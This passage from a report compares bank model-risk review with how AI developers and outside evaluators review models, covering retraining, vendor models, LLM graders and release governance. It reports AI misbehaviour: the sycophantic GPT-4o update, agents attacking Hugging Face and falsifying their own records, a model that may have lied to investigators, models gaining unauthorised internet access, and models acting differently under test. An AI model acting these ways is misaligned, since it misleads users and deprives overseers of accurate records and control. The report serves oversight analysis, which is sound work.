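To see how much this matters, D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of an image-recognition model. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. (The last column below assumes that the copies' accuracies follow a bell curve.)

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Likely gap between best and worst copy |
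|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 11 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. The team found something similar with BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained five copies and adapted each one twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's guesses and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

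Simple models can have this problem too. The same paper describes 1,000 linear formulas that predict eye pressure from genes. They performed about equally well on British patients, but their ranking on those patients was a poor guide to their ranking on others. An ordinary scorecard can therefore be underspecified, although with a machine-learning model, many more formulas usually fit the data about equally well.

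A reviewer can test for this without waiting for defaults. She can ask the developers to train ten copies of the model and compare their forecasts for borrowers unlike those in the training data, such as long-serving employees without savings. If the copies disagree, the data do not determine which forecast is right, and somebody has to use judgement. Agreement is weaker evidence, as it is with a challenger model. The remedy may not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time stamps, and it predicted just as well on such data.

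They conclude that a stress-test result applies to the trained copy that was tested, not to the method that produced it. This is awkward for a bank that retrains its models often.

### Retraining can outpace review

If the lender that makes 700 loans a month now retrains its model monthly and a full validation takes three months, the lender will have replaced the model three times before the reviewer signs her report.

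Comparing forecasts with outcomes also becomes harder. The reviewer needs about 1,400 loans to have a good chance of noticing that the default rate has risen from 2% to 3%, and no version of the model has more than 700. With 700 loans and the same risk of a false alarm, she would catch the rise only about half the time. She can pool loans from several versions, but only by assuming that the versions behave alike, which underspecification gives her reason to doubt.

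A model retrained on recent loans adapts sooner than one that a bank rebuilds every five years, but it can learn only from loans whose outcomes are known. If the lender waits 12 months to see who defaults, even the newest version has learned nothing from the loans made since the layoffs began.

KPMG's *How AI is changing model risk management* (2026) argues that quarterly or annual reviews of AI models are no longer enough. It recommends continuous monitoring, with a rule set in advance for which changes need validation before they go live. This seems right, but the bank should compare each new version with the last fully validated one, not with last month's. Suppose the rule exempts any retraining that changes the average forecast by less than 2% compared with last month's version. Twelve monthly increases of 1% would all be exempt, but together they would raise the forecast by about 13%.

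### Three older deployments

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets, about how the pandemic had affected their machine learning. About 35% reported that their models were performing worse (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021), but the survey did not measure how much worse the models got or what that cost. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020), a longer article on the survey, reports that banks had to recalibrate traditional models too, so the survey is not evidence that machine learning performed worse than older methods during the pandemic. About 35% of the banks said the pandemic had made them more willing to use machine learning.

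Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from Epic Systems, a medical-records company, to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

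Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined the model's target. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes alone and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition of sepsis from the researchers'.

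Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared patient numbers and sepsis alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case in spring 2020. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%. Michigan paused the alerts within a month of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker than usual, so many of the extra alerts may have been right.

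The nurses had reason to complain because they had to deal with every false alarm, whereas a lending team that gains from an optimistic scorecard has no such reason. But the nurses could object only to alerts they received. The more serious fault was missed cases of sepsis, which produce no alert, so it took a study to uncover it.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adapt to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems. But to catch 60% of cases, one system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many cases or raise too many alerts. These results came out about four years after the release, and in August 2025 more than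 100 organisations were still using the first version. Epic models for other purposes also performed poorly. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined tests from many hospitals and found that three of Epic's models fell short of the performance the company had reported.

The first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, closely related to the formula in an ordinary scorecard. Its main faults had little to do with machine learning, and any hospital could have found them by testing the model on its own patients.

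Zillow, an American property website, began buying and reselling homes in 2018. It had to forecast what each house would sell for more than six months later, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow then wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million and closed its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices".

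Investors who sued Zillow give a different account, summarised in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). They say the company had fallen behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster, adding overlays to the prices that the algorithm and Zillow's analysts had set. They also say the algorithm had at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, ruled that the investors could sue as a group. Real Estate News (2026) reported in August that Zillow had asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling. If the investors are right, validating the algorithm alone would have missed the decision that caused much of the damage.

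### A language model has no single job

A language model trained on a vast amount of text can write a reply to almost anything. A reviewer normally judges a model against its purpose, but a bank may use the same language model to read payslips and to draft memos for loan officers. US guidance on model risk excludes these models, so each bank has to decide what to test them against.

McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends reviewing each use of a model separately, because the same model can be harmless in one use and risky in another. Few banks seem ready to do this. In its survey of European banks, 18% had developed validation standards for generative AI and 4% had built dedicated validation tools. Most of the survey's percentages on generative AI would fit a sample of 28 banks, in which case the 4% is one bank.

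For some uses, a language model can be easier to review than a scorecard. If the model reads income from a payslip, a reviewer can check its answer against the payslip the same day, whereas she has to wait more than a year to learn whether a scorecard was right.

A loan memo has no single correct version. Suppose two experienced loan officers each mark the same 100 memos as good or bad, and agree on only 85. Their marks are too inconsistent for a reviewer to tell a model that writes 90% good memos from one that writes 93%. The reviewer will do better to ask narrower questions, such as whether every figure in the memo also appears in the loan application.

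### Using one model to grade another

Reading thousands of memos takes a lot of staff time, so developers often have a second language model grade them. The reviewer can measure how reliable this grader is by having people mark a sample of the memos. Suppose the grader passes 95% of the good memos and 20% of the bad ones. If g is the share of memos that are good, the grader passes 0.95g + 0.20(1 − g) of all memos.

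Now suppose the vendor replaces the model that writes the memos. The new version makes more mistakes but writes more smoothly, so the grader overlooks more of them.

| | Good memos | Bad memos that the grader passes | Pass rate the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 20% | 87.5% |
| New version | 80% | 60% | 88.0% |

The share of bad memos has doubled, but the bank sees a slight improvement. Correcting for the grader's known errors does not help, because the bank measured those errors on the old version's memos and there has since been concept drift in the grader itself. The correction gives (0.88 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or 91% good memos, when the true figure is 80%.

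People therefore need to grade a fresh sample whenever the vendor changes the model. In 200 memos from the new version, they would find about 40 bad ones instead of 20, far more than chance would explain. A grader from the same vendor may be a particularly poor choice, since it may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it grades. Investors who relied on a second rating agency for CDOs had the same problem.

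### When the vendor changes the model

Suppose the bank keeps 1,000 payslips whose incomes its staff have verified. The old version of the language model read 970 correctly, and the new one reads 975, having corrected 25 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If all 20 new mistakes are on payslips of people paid weekly, the new version may be reporting a week's pay as a month's. The scorecard would then score those applicants as if they earned less than a quarter of their real income, and the bank would probably refuse many of them. The bank never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid, so its default figures would not reveal the mistake. The reviewer can find it in an afternoon by checking which answers changed as well as the total.

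It is less clear what she can do about it. If a new version of the bank's own scorecard fails her tests, she can insist that the bank go back to the old one. But a vendor may retire the old version of its model on a date it chooses. If she then rejects the new version, the bank must switch vendors or have staff read the payslips, and either is much more expensive than going back to an old scorecard.

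Published test results are a poor substitute for the bank's own. Vendors report scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions, but the questions and answers can end up in later models' training data. A high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. The bank has to send its private payslips to the vendor each time it runs its own test, but they avoid this problem as long as the contract stops the vendor from training on them. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so even good private results may not fully carry over to ordinary use.

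A language model can also go out of date without changing. One trained on text written before 2026 will probably describe SR 11-7 as the current US guidance on model risk, which has been wrong since April. The bank can give the model a library of current documents, but its answers then depend on somebody keeping the library up to date. KPMG's list of things to test includes whether such a library is current.

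### What can a bank learn about a vendor's model?

| What the reviewer wants to know | Can the bank find out? |
|---|---|
| How well the model does the bank's own task | Yes, by running it on private cases with known answers |
| Whether the model has changed | Usually, by sending it the same inputs every day |
| Why it makes a particular mistake | Seldom; the reviewer can only look for patterns in the errors |
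| What text it learned from | Only as far as the vendor discloses it |
| How long the current version will be available | Only if the contract or the vendor gives a date |
| Which other banks rely on it | Not from the bank's own tests, though a supervisor could ask every bank |

The daily check takes little work. Suppose the bank sends the same 200 payslips every morning, and chance alone changes 1% of the answers from one day to the next. On a normal day about two answers will differ. Nine or more would differ on fewer than one day in 4,000, so if that happens, the vendor has almost certainly changed something. (This assumes that the chance differences are independent of one another.)

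A bank can detect many problems with a vendor's model without seeing how it works. The Michigan researchers needed only the sepsis model's scores and the patients' records to discover that it missed two-thirds of cases. Finding the cause of a problem is harder, because the people who know how the model was built work for the vendor. Bholat and colleagues warned in 2020 that this makes bought models harder to understand and monitor. KPMG advises banks to seek contracts that give them audit rights and control over changes to the model. A very large bank may get such terms from a leading AI company, but a community bank probably has to accept the standard contract.

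### Many banks, few vendors

Thorough testing of a vendor's model does not show a bank how many other banks depend on the same model. Suppose twenty banks each use a language model to read payslips, and each model has a 2% chance of developing a serious fault in a year.

| | Banks affected in an average year | Chance that 5 or more are affected in one year | Chance that all 20 are |
|---|---|---|---|
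| Twenty separate models | 0.4 | About 1 in 26,000 | Practically zero |
| Three vendors, serving 8, 7 and 5 banks | 0.4 | 5.9% | 1 in 125,000 |
| One vendor | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

A reviewer at any of these banks would correctly estimate her own bank's risk at 2% in all three cases. Only someone who looks at the banks together would see the difference. The difference also matters to customers. If one bank's model misreads weekly payslips, an applicant it wrongly refuses can go to another bank, but if every bank uses that model, they will all refuse her. Bholat and colleagues raised the same concern about machine learning, warning that reliance on one provider could lead to herding and even threaten the financial system.

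Sharing a vendor has advantages too. A fault that one bank discovers can be repaired for all of them, and a large vendor can afford more testing than twenty banks could separately. A bank can keep a second vendor in reserve for protection, but it should check that the second product runs on a different underlying model. Even models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, so their mistakes may be less independent than assumed in the middle row of the table.

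### Should reviewers examine the model or the whole system?

One view is that the old principles still work and only the tests need to change. Patrick Harker's argument that examiners already have usable tools is close to this view. The older deployments mostly support it. Epic's model had a badly chosen target, the pandemic changed the conditions that banks' models had learned from, and Zillow suffered from a poor forecast, an aggressive overlay or both. A bank reviewer in 2011 would have recognised all these problems. Under the old principles, even a vendor's new version is a model change that needs fresh validation.

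The opposing view is that reviewers should look beyond the model to the whole system and what it is allowed to do. KPMG calls traditional frameworks insufficient for AI, but it sells help with replacing them. Agents are a better reason to take this view seriously. Suppose an agent settles customers' disputes in 20 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, it will get all 20 steps right in only 82% of disputes. A reviewer who tested each step separately could report 99% accuracy at every step and miss that the agent makes at least one error in 18% of disputes.

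The bank can also make an agent more dangerous without changing the model, for example by letting it pay refunds that it previously only drafted for staff to approve. But if the agent can pay at most $200 at a time and 500 times a day, and staff check the payments every morning, the bank can lose no more than $100,000 between checks. That limit holds however badly the model performs, and the reviewer can calculate it without knowing anything about the vendor's training data. Similarly, a limit on unsold homes would have reduced Zillow's losses whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in the overlays.

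Defenders of the old principles can reply that supervisors have always counted wrong use as part of model risk, so a good reviewer would have asked about permissions anyway. They can also point out that ceilings do not prevent every harm; a limit on payments, for example, does not help the weekly-paid applicant whose income the model misread. The old principles with new tests seem adequate for a model that only reads or writes text for a person to check, but the case for reviewing the whole system is much stronger when an agent acts by itself.

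Incident records from banks could show whether testing the model or reviewing the whole system prevents more harm. For each incident, an investigator would ask whether testing the model on the bank's own cases would have revealed the fault beforehand. If it usually would have, banks mainly need better tests. If the models had usually passed such tests and the harm came from permissions or from how the parts worked together, reviewers should spend more of their time on the system.

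A bank could also plant faults in test copies of its systems and give the copies to two teams, one that only tests the models and one that reviews the systems as a whole. If one team finds 40% of the faults and the other 60%, about 75 planted faults per team would usually be enough to show that the difference is not luck. The mix of faults would largely decide which team finds more, because a team that only tests models will never find a fault such as an agent with access to an account it does not need, so the fairest mix would be the one in the incident records.

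## Has internal challenge held up at companies that build AI models?

When an AI developer changes a model, its own staff are usually the main reviewers of the new version before customers get it. A bank that uses the model to read payslips depends on those reviewers without knowing who they are. Much less is known about how they work than about how reviewers in banks work, and most of that information comes from the developers themselves.

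### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains such a model partly by having it write replies, scoring them, and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

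The update then went through the usual review. It did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of these testers said the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test before release measured it.

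The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 10 of every 100 conversations the user describes a bad plan, such as stopping a medicine. Users approve of 63 of the other 90 replies, whichever version they are using. The old version warns against the bad plans, and users approve of 3 of those 10 replies. The new version praises the plans, and users approve of 9. Approval rises from 66% to 72%, entirely because of the conversations in which the advice got worse. OpenAI had also trained the update to earn approval, so the trial partly measured whether that training had worked.

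A few experts had a bad feeling about an OpenAI update, but its results were good, and OpenAI chose to release it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called that explanation "relatively thin" but compared OpenAI's longer account of 2 May to a good postmortem of a service outage.

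OpenAI's decision resembles JPMorgan's in the London Whale case, because both companies gave a favoured number more weight than experts' doubts. JPMorgan relied on a new VaR figure, and OpenAI relied on users' approval. The doubts were also easy to set aside because neither group of experts had identified the actual fault.

However, OpenAI had not exceeded a limit for sycophancy, because it had never set one. It also reversed the decision within days, which was much easier for a company that still had the old version than for traders whose positions were too large to sell quickly. A week after the release, it publicly admitted that it had made "the wrong call". But OpenAI wrote both accounts itself, and it did not disclose how many testers had doubts or who made the decision.

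One of the assumptions behind the review was also out of date. OpenAI wrote that it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Sycophancy that would be a nuisance in an email draft can be dangerous to someone in distress. But the safety tests that could block a release mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned early trials with volunteers. The promise formally gives expert testers more say over launches. It may be hard to keep, because testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI did not specify how strong a doubt must be to stop an update.

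### How much time do testers get?

In the same month, the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its models (summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers of GPT-4 had six months and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

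Automation may explain part of the cut. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks from its models, distinguishes automated tests from slower "deep dive" studies. These studies may involve human experts and serve partly to check the automated tests.

Automation can make up for lost testing time with some faults but not others. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, and ten testers each hold 100 conversations a day. They have a 39% chance of seeing it in five days, and would almost certainly see it several times in six months. An automated test could run a million conversations in a day and produce the fault about 100 times, but it would miss them all unless somebody had designed it to look for that fault. OpenAI's testers noticed something odd about GPT-4o in the time they had, and with more time they might have worked out what it was.

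The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In December 2025 the company had been looking for a new head of preparedness, whose duties would include setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards. It offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Equity is normal pay for senior staff at a technology company, but it means the head of preparedness gains when a successful launch raises the company's value.

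### Who can stop a release?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each release the framework covers and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision and can do so without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses whether to reappoint them. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, so it would not have applied to sycophancy.

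This group formally has less authority than JPMorgan's model reviewers, who could refuse approval. Those reviewers still approved the VaR model, so having a veto does not guarantee challenge. There is also a reasonable case for having one accountable person decide, since experts who lose nothing from a delay may block too much. But members of the group who want to be reappointed have a reason not to object too often.

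Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in its July 2026 version, has the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decide whether to go ahead. This seems to give the officer a veto, although the officer also runs the policy and helps propose changes to it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the same risk anyway.

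Anthropic also promises to protect staff who report violations, and not to use contract terms that discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. The second promise could matter a lot to a reviewer who loses an argument, since Paul Moore's settlement with HBOS kept him from speaking publicly for years.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy commits it to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that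 no competitor will soon have one. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. A reviewer can't hold her company to a fixed limit if the limit depends on what its rivals do, although one developer's restraint may achieve little if another releases the same thing a month later.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. When a model crosses one, Google assesses the risk and writes a response plan. If it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the dangerous level, the plan may include changing the threshold. Such a change can be right, because some thresholds are set too low, but JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse also had plausible reasons for changing a measure while they were over a limit. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside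 analysis, found that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

In at least one recent case, a threshold may have slowed a developer down. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It paused some training (Kanchwala, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

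The case is hard to interpret because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company the month before, and that attack might have led to a pause even without a threshold. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as a model approached the framework's highest level, but it had stated there in advance that it expected to update the framework before reaching that level.

### What do outside evaluators get to see?

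Developers also invite outside groups to test their models or check their reasoning, on terms that vary a lot. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of its contracts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's policy sets rules for outside reviews of its risk reports.

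| | What evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | Early versions of models, in some cases without safeguards or with the model's written reasoning | OpenAI reviews and approves publications |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Each developer's most capable internal models, their written reasoning and other non-public information | Developers could redact their own information, but could not veto the report |
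| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A risk report with only legally necessary redactions | Reviewers may publish anything except confidential information |

METR had more editorial freedom in its pilot than in its earlier arrangements, but until a developer approved the use of its non-public information, that developer could withdraw without the public knowing. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's private findings, readers would not know.

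Anthropic's rules require an outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. Anthropic announced that, since April 2026, the Trust must also approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report around the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment. Because a risk report covers models already in use, the reviewers' comments may come long after a model's release. Banks under SR 11-7 were normally supposed to validate a model before using it.

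### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains in unusual detail what OpenAI let outsiders examine afterwards. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

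The investigators started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI added about 200 more at their request. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

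It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they could trace 99 of 100 messages to an agent. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which the investigators had missed on earlier visits. An outside reviewer who had accepted the first selection would have written a less accurate report in good faith.

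OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. A bank examiner would probably start with three others: whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and said its own researchers could not use either. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than 100. METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

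The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. METR's problem was similar to that of JPMorgan's reviewers, who relied on test results from the unit they were checking, but METR disclosed it and checked what it could by hand.

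### Are outside evaluators independent?

METR took no fee from OpenAI for the investigation, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Payment alone does not show whether an assessor can challenge a developer effectively, since banks also pay their own reviewers. It is more useful to consider what the assessor could lose by objecting. An assessor that embarrasses a developer could lose access to its models, much as a rating agency that was too strict could lose a customer.

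METR wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and how hard it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. In the August investigation, it also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It stands by its conclusions in both reports.

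In its policy, Anthropic rules out reviewers with a financial interest in the company and warns against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. METR probably passes because it depends on developers only in part, but that dependence is still a real weakness.

Developers can reply that close cooperation gives evaluators better information. OpenAI argues that lasting relationships built on trusted access make assessments more useful. The August investigation supports this, because OpenAI twice expanded the data it provided and nine of its researchers helped the investigators understand it. METR (2025) also received an unredacted risk report from Anthropic, along with a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. Without this help, an outsider would struggle with the volume of data. Anthropic had to scan about 481 million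 transcripts to find four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised internet access during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Even Anthropic did not discover one January case until August.

There is a good argument for outside evaluators and developers to cooperate, but cooperation does not require the developer to choose who evaluates its models and what they may ask. Bank examiners also depend on bank staff to explain the data, but the bank cannot turn them away. By the standard applied to banks, outside evaluators are fairly independent in their pay but much less independent in their access. Their criticisms deserve a good deal of trust because they had reasons to hold back. A report of no problems deserves less weight, especially on questions the developer kept out of scope.

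Reviewers also have little influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC judged a bank's review process by whether the bank could point to actual cases in which review had changed a model or its use. Outside reviewers of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download, recommended changes to the way OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The advice improved the test, but OpenAI did not report that the advice changed the model or the decision to release it.

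## Which arrangements would make challenge work on a deployed AI model?

A reviewer's recommendation changes little unless somebody has to act on it, and banks have had longer than AI developers to work out who that should be. Two surveys from 2026 describe what banks do. Risk.net, a trade publication, benchmarked 44 banks for its *Model Risk* study. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed model risk staff before SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7 in April, but did not state how many answered. In both surveys the banks described their own practices, so the results probably make those practices look better than they are.

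### What banks do at present

In ProSight's survey, 89% of respondents said their bank's model risk team reported to an independent control group, such as risk management. Oversight is much weaker once a model is in use. Risk.net found strong validation before deployment but ad hoc escalation of breaches afterwards, even at some large lenders. Many banks had no documented plan for the failure of one of their most important models. Only 40% of ProSight's respondents said their bank would pause a model after a severe enough finding.

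Generative AI gets even less attention. Some 44% of ProSight's respondents did not monitor or test individual uses of AI, and another 31% did so ad hoc. The most common control by far was having a person check the output, which 71% relied on. But only one in five banks in the Risk.net study used tools to measure whether such checks work, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Only one bank, a specialist European lender, recorded and reviewed everything its generative models received and produced (WatersTechnology, *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*). Almost a third of banks had partly automated the testing of these models, but *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely* found that few let one language model grade and approve another without human sign-off. That caution seems wise, since a grader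 can miss exactly the mistakes that a new version makes.

Reviewers are also short of time. Risk.net found them taking on more AI work with flat resources. Some teams look after a few dozen models, while one very large US bank has at least 2,500. Any new duty has to replace an old one, so banks told Risk.net they would cut work on less important models. *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports complaints that validating these models takes up scarce staff time.

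### Approvals that expire

An approved model normally stays in use until someone successfully argues for removing it. A bank could instead have each approval expire on a set date unless the model passes its tests again.

The length of the approval matters. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the new VaR model on 30 January 2012 and asked the Chief Investment Office (CIO) to automate its spreadsheets, but the CIO never did. A 30-day approval would have expired on 29 February, before the very large trades of late March, while a 90-day approval would have expired five weeks after the traders had stopped buying.

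International rules already treat trading models roughly this way. A trading desk may use its own model to calculate capital only while the model passes its tests, which banks must repeat every quarter. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a desk that has more than 12 exceptions in a year against its 99% VaR must switch to a standard formula. It can return to its own model only after it has met the exceptions requirement over the past 12 months and the model's daily profits and losses closely match those in the bank's books. A day with missing figures counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve a desk's record.

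However, a model that produces exceptions at five times the rate it should would still stay within the 12-exception limit about half the time.

If a bank with 3,000 models spent ten working days a year re-approving each one, it would need about 136 full-time reviewers. Re-approving only the 300 most important models would take about 14. Most banks already review those models annually; more than 90% of respondents to an earlier survey by RMA, a risk managers' association, said they did. For these models, the main change would be that failing the review has a consequence.

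An expiry date is easy to get around by extending it repeatedly. A bank can make this harder by requiring someone more senior to sign each successive extension.

### Triggers with an action attached

About seven in ten banks automatically escalate breaches of their risk appetite, the amount of risk they have decided to accept, according to Risk.net's *71% of banks automate escalation of appetite breaches*. Escalation informs a senior person but does not oblige that person to act. Credit Suisse's committee, for example, received Archegos's readings in September 2020 and asked to hear more at a later meeting.

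A complete trigger specifies the action as well as the threshold. Credit Suisse could have decided in advance that a client at twice its stress limit gets no new or renewed swaps until it posts more margin. Archegos was above three times its limit in July 2020, so this rule would have prevented the bank from renewing any Archegos swaps in September at the old margin. The drawback is that the bank would also turn away some harmless clients, and a few would take their business elsewhere.

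Ye (2026), in *Four in five banks report breaching risk appetite in past year*, found that the banks with no breaches had "skinnier" frameworks. The reason could simply be that fewer limits give fewer chances of a breach. If each limit has a 3% chance of a breach in a year, independently of the others, a bank with 50 limits has a 78% chance of at least one breach, and a bank with 15 limits has a 37% chance. But a bank can also avoid triggering challenge by setting few limits or setting them high. Examiners should therefore examine banks that report no breaches at least as closely as those that report some.

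### Penalties that rise with failures

Basel's capital multiplier raises a bank's capital requirement when its model has a bad record, without a reviewer having to win an argument. The multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70 at the fifth exception in a year and reaches 2.00 at the tenth. If a bank's whole trading requirement scales with the multiplier and starts at $3 billion, the fifth exception adds $400 million and the tenth brings the total increase to $1 billion.

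The multiplier alone is a weak deterrent to a bank that understates its risk on purpose. If a bank reports half its true risk every day, it will have about 30 exceptions a year (assuming a bell curve) and receive the top multiplier of 2.00. Its capital will then equal its true risk, while an honest bank holds 1.50 times its true risk, so the dishonest bank still holds a third less. It should worry more about the supervisor's right to withdraw the model altogether and the 12-exception limit on each desk.

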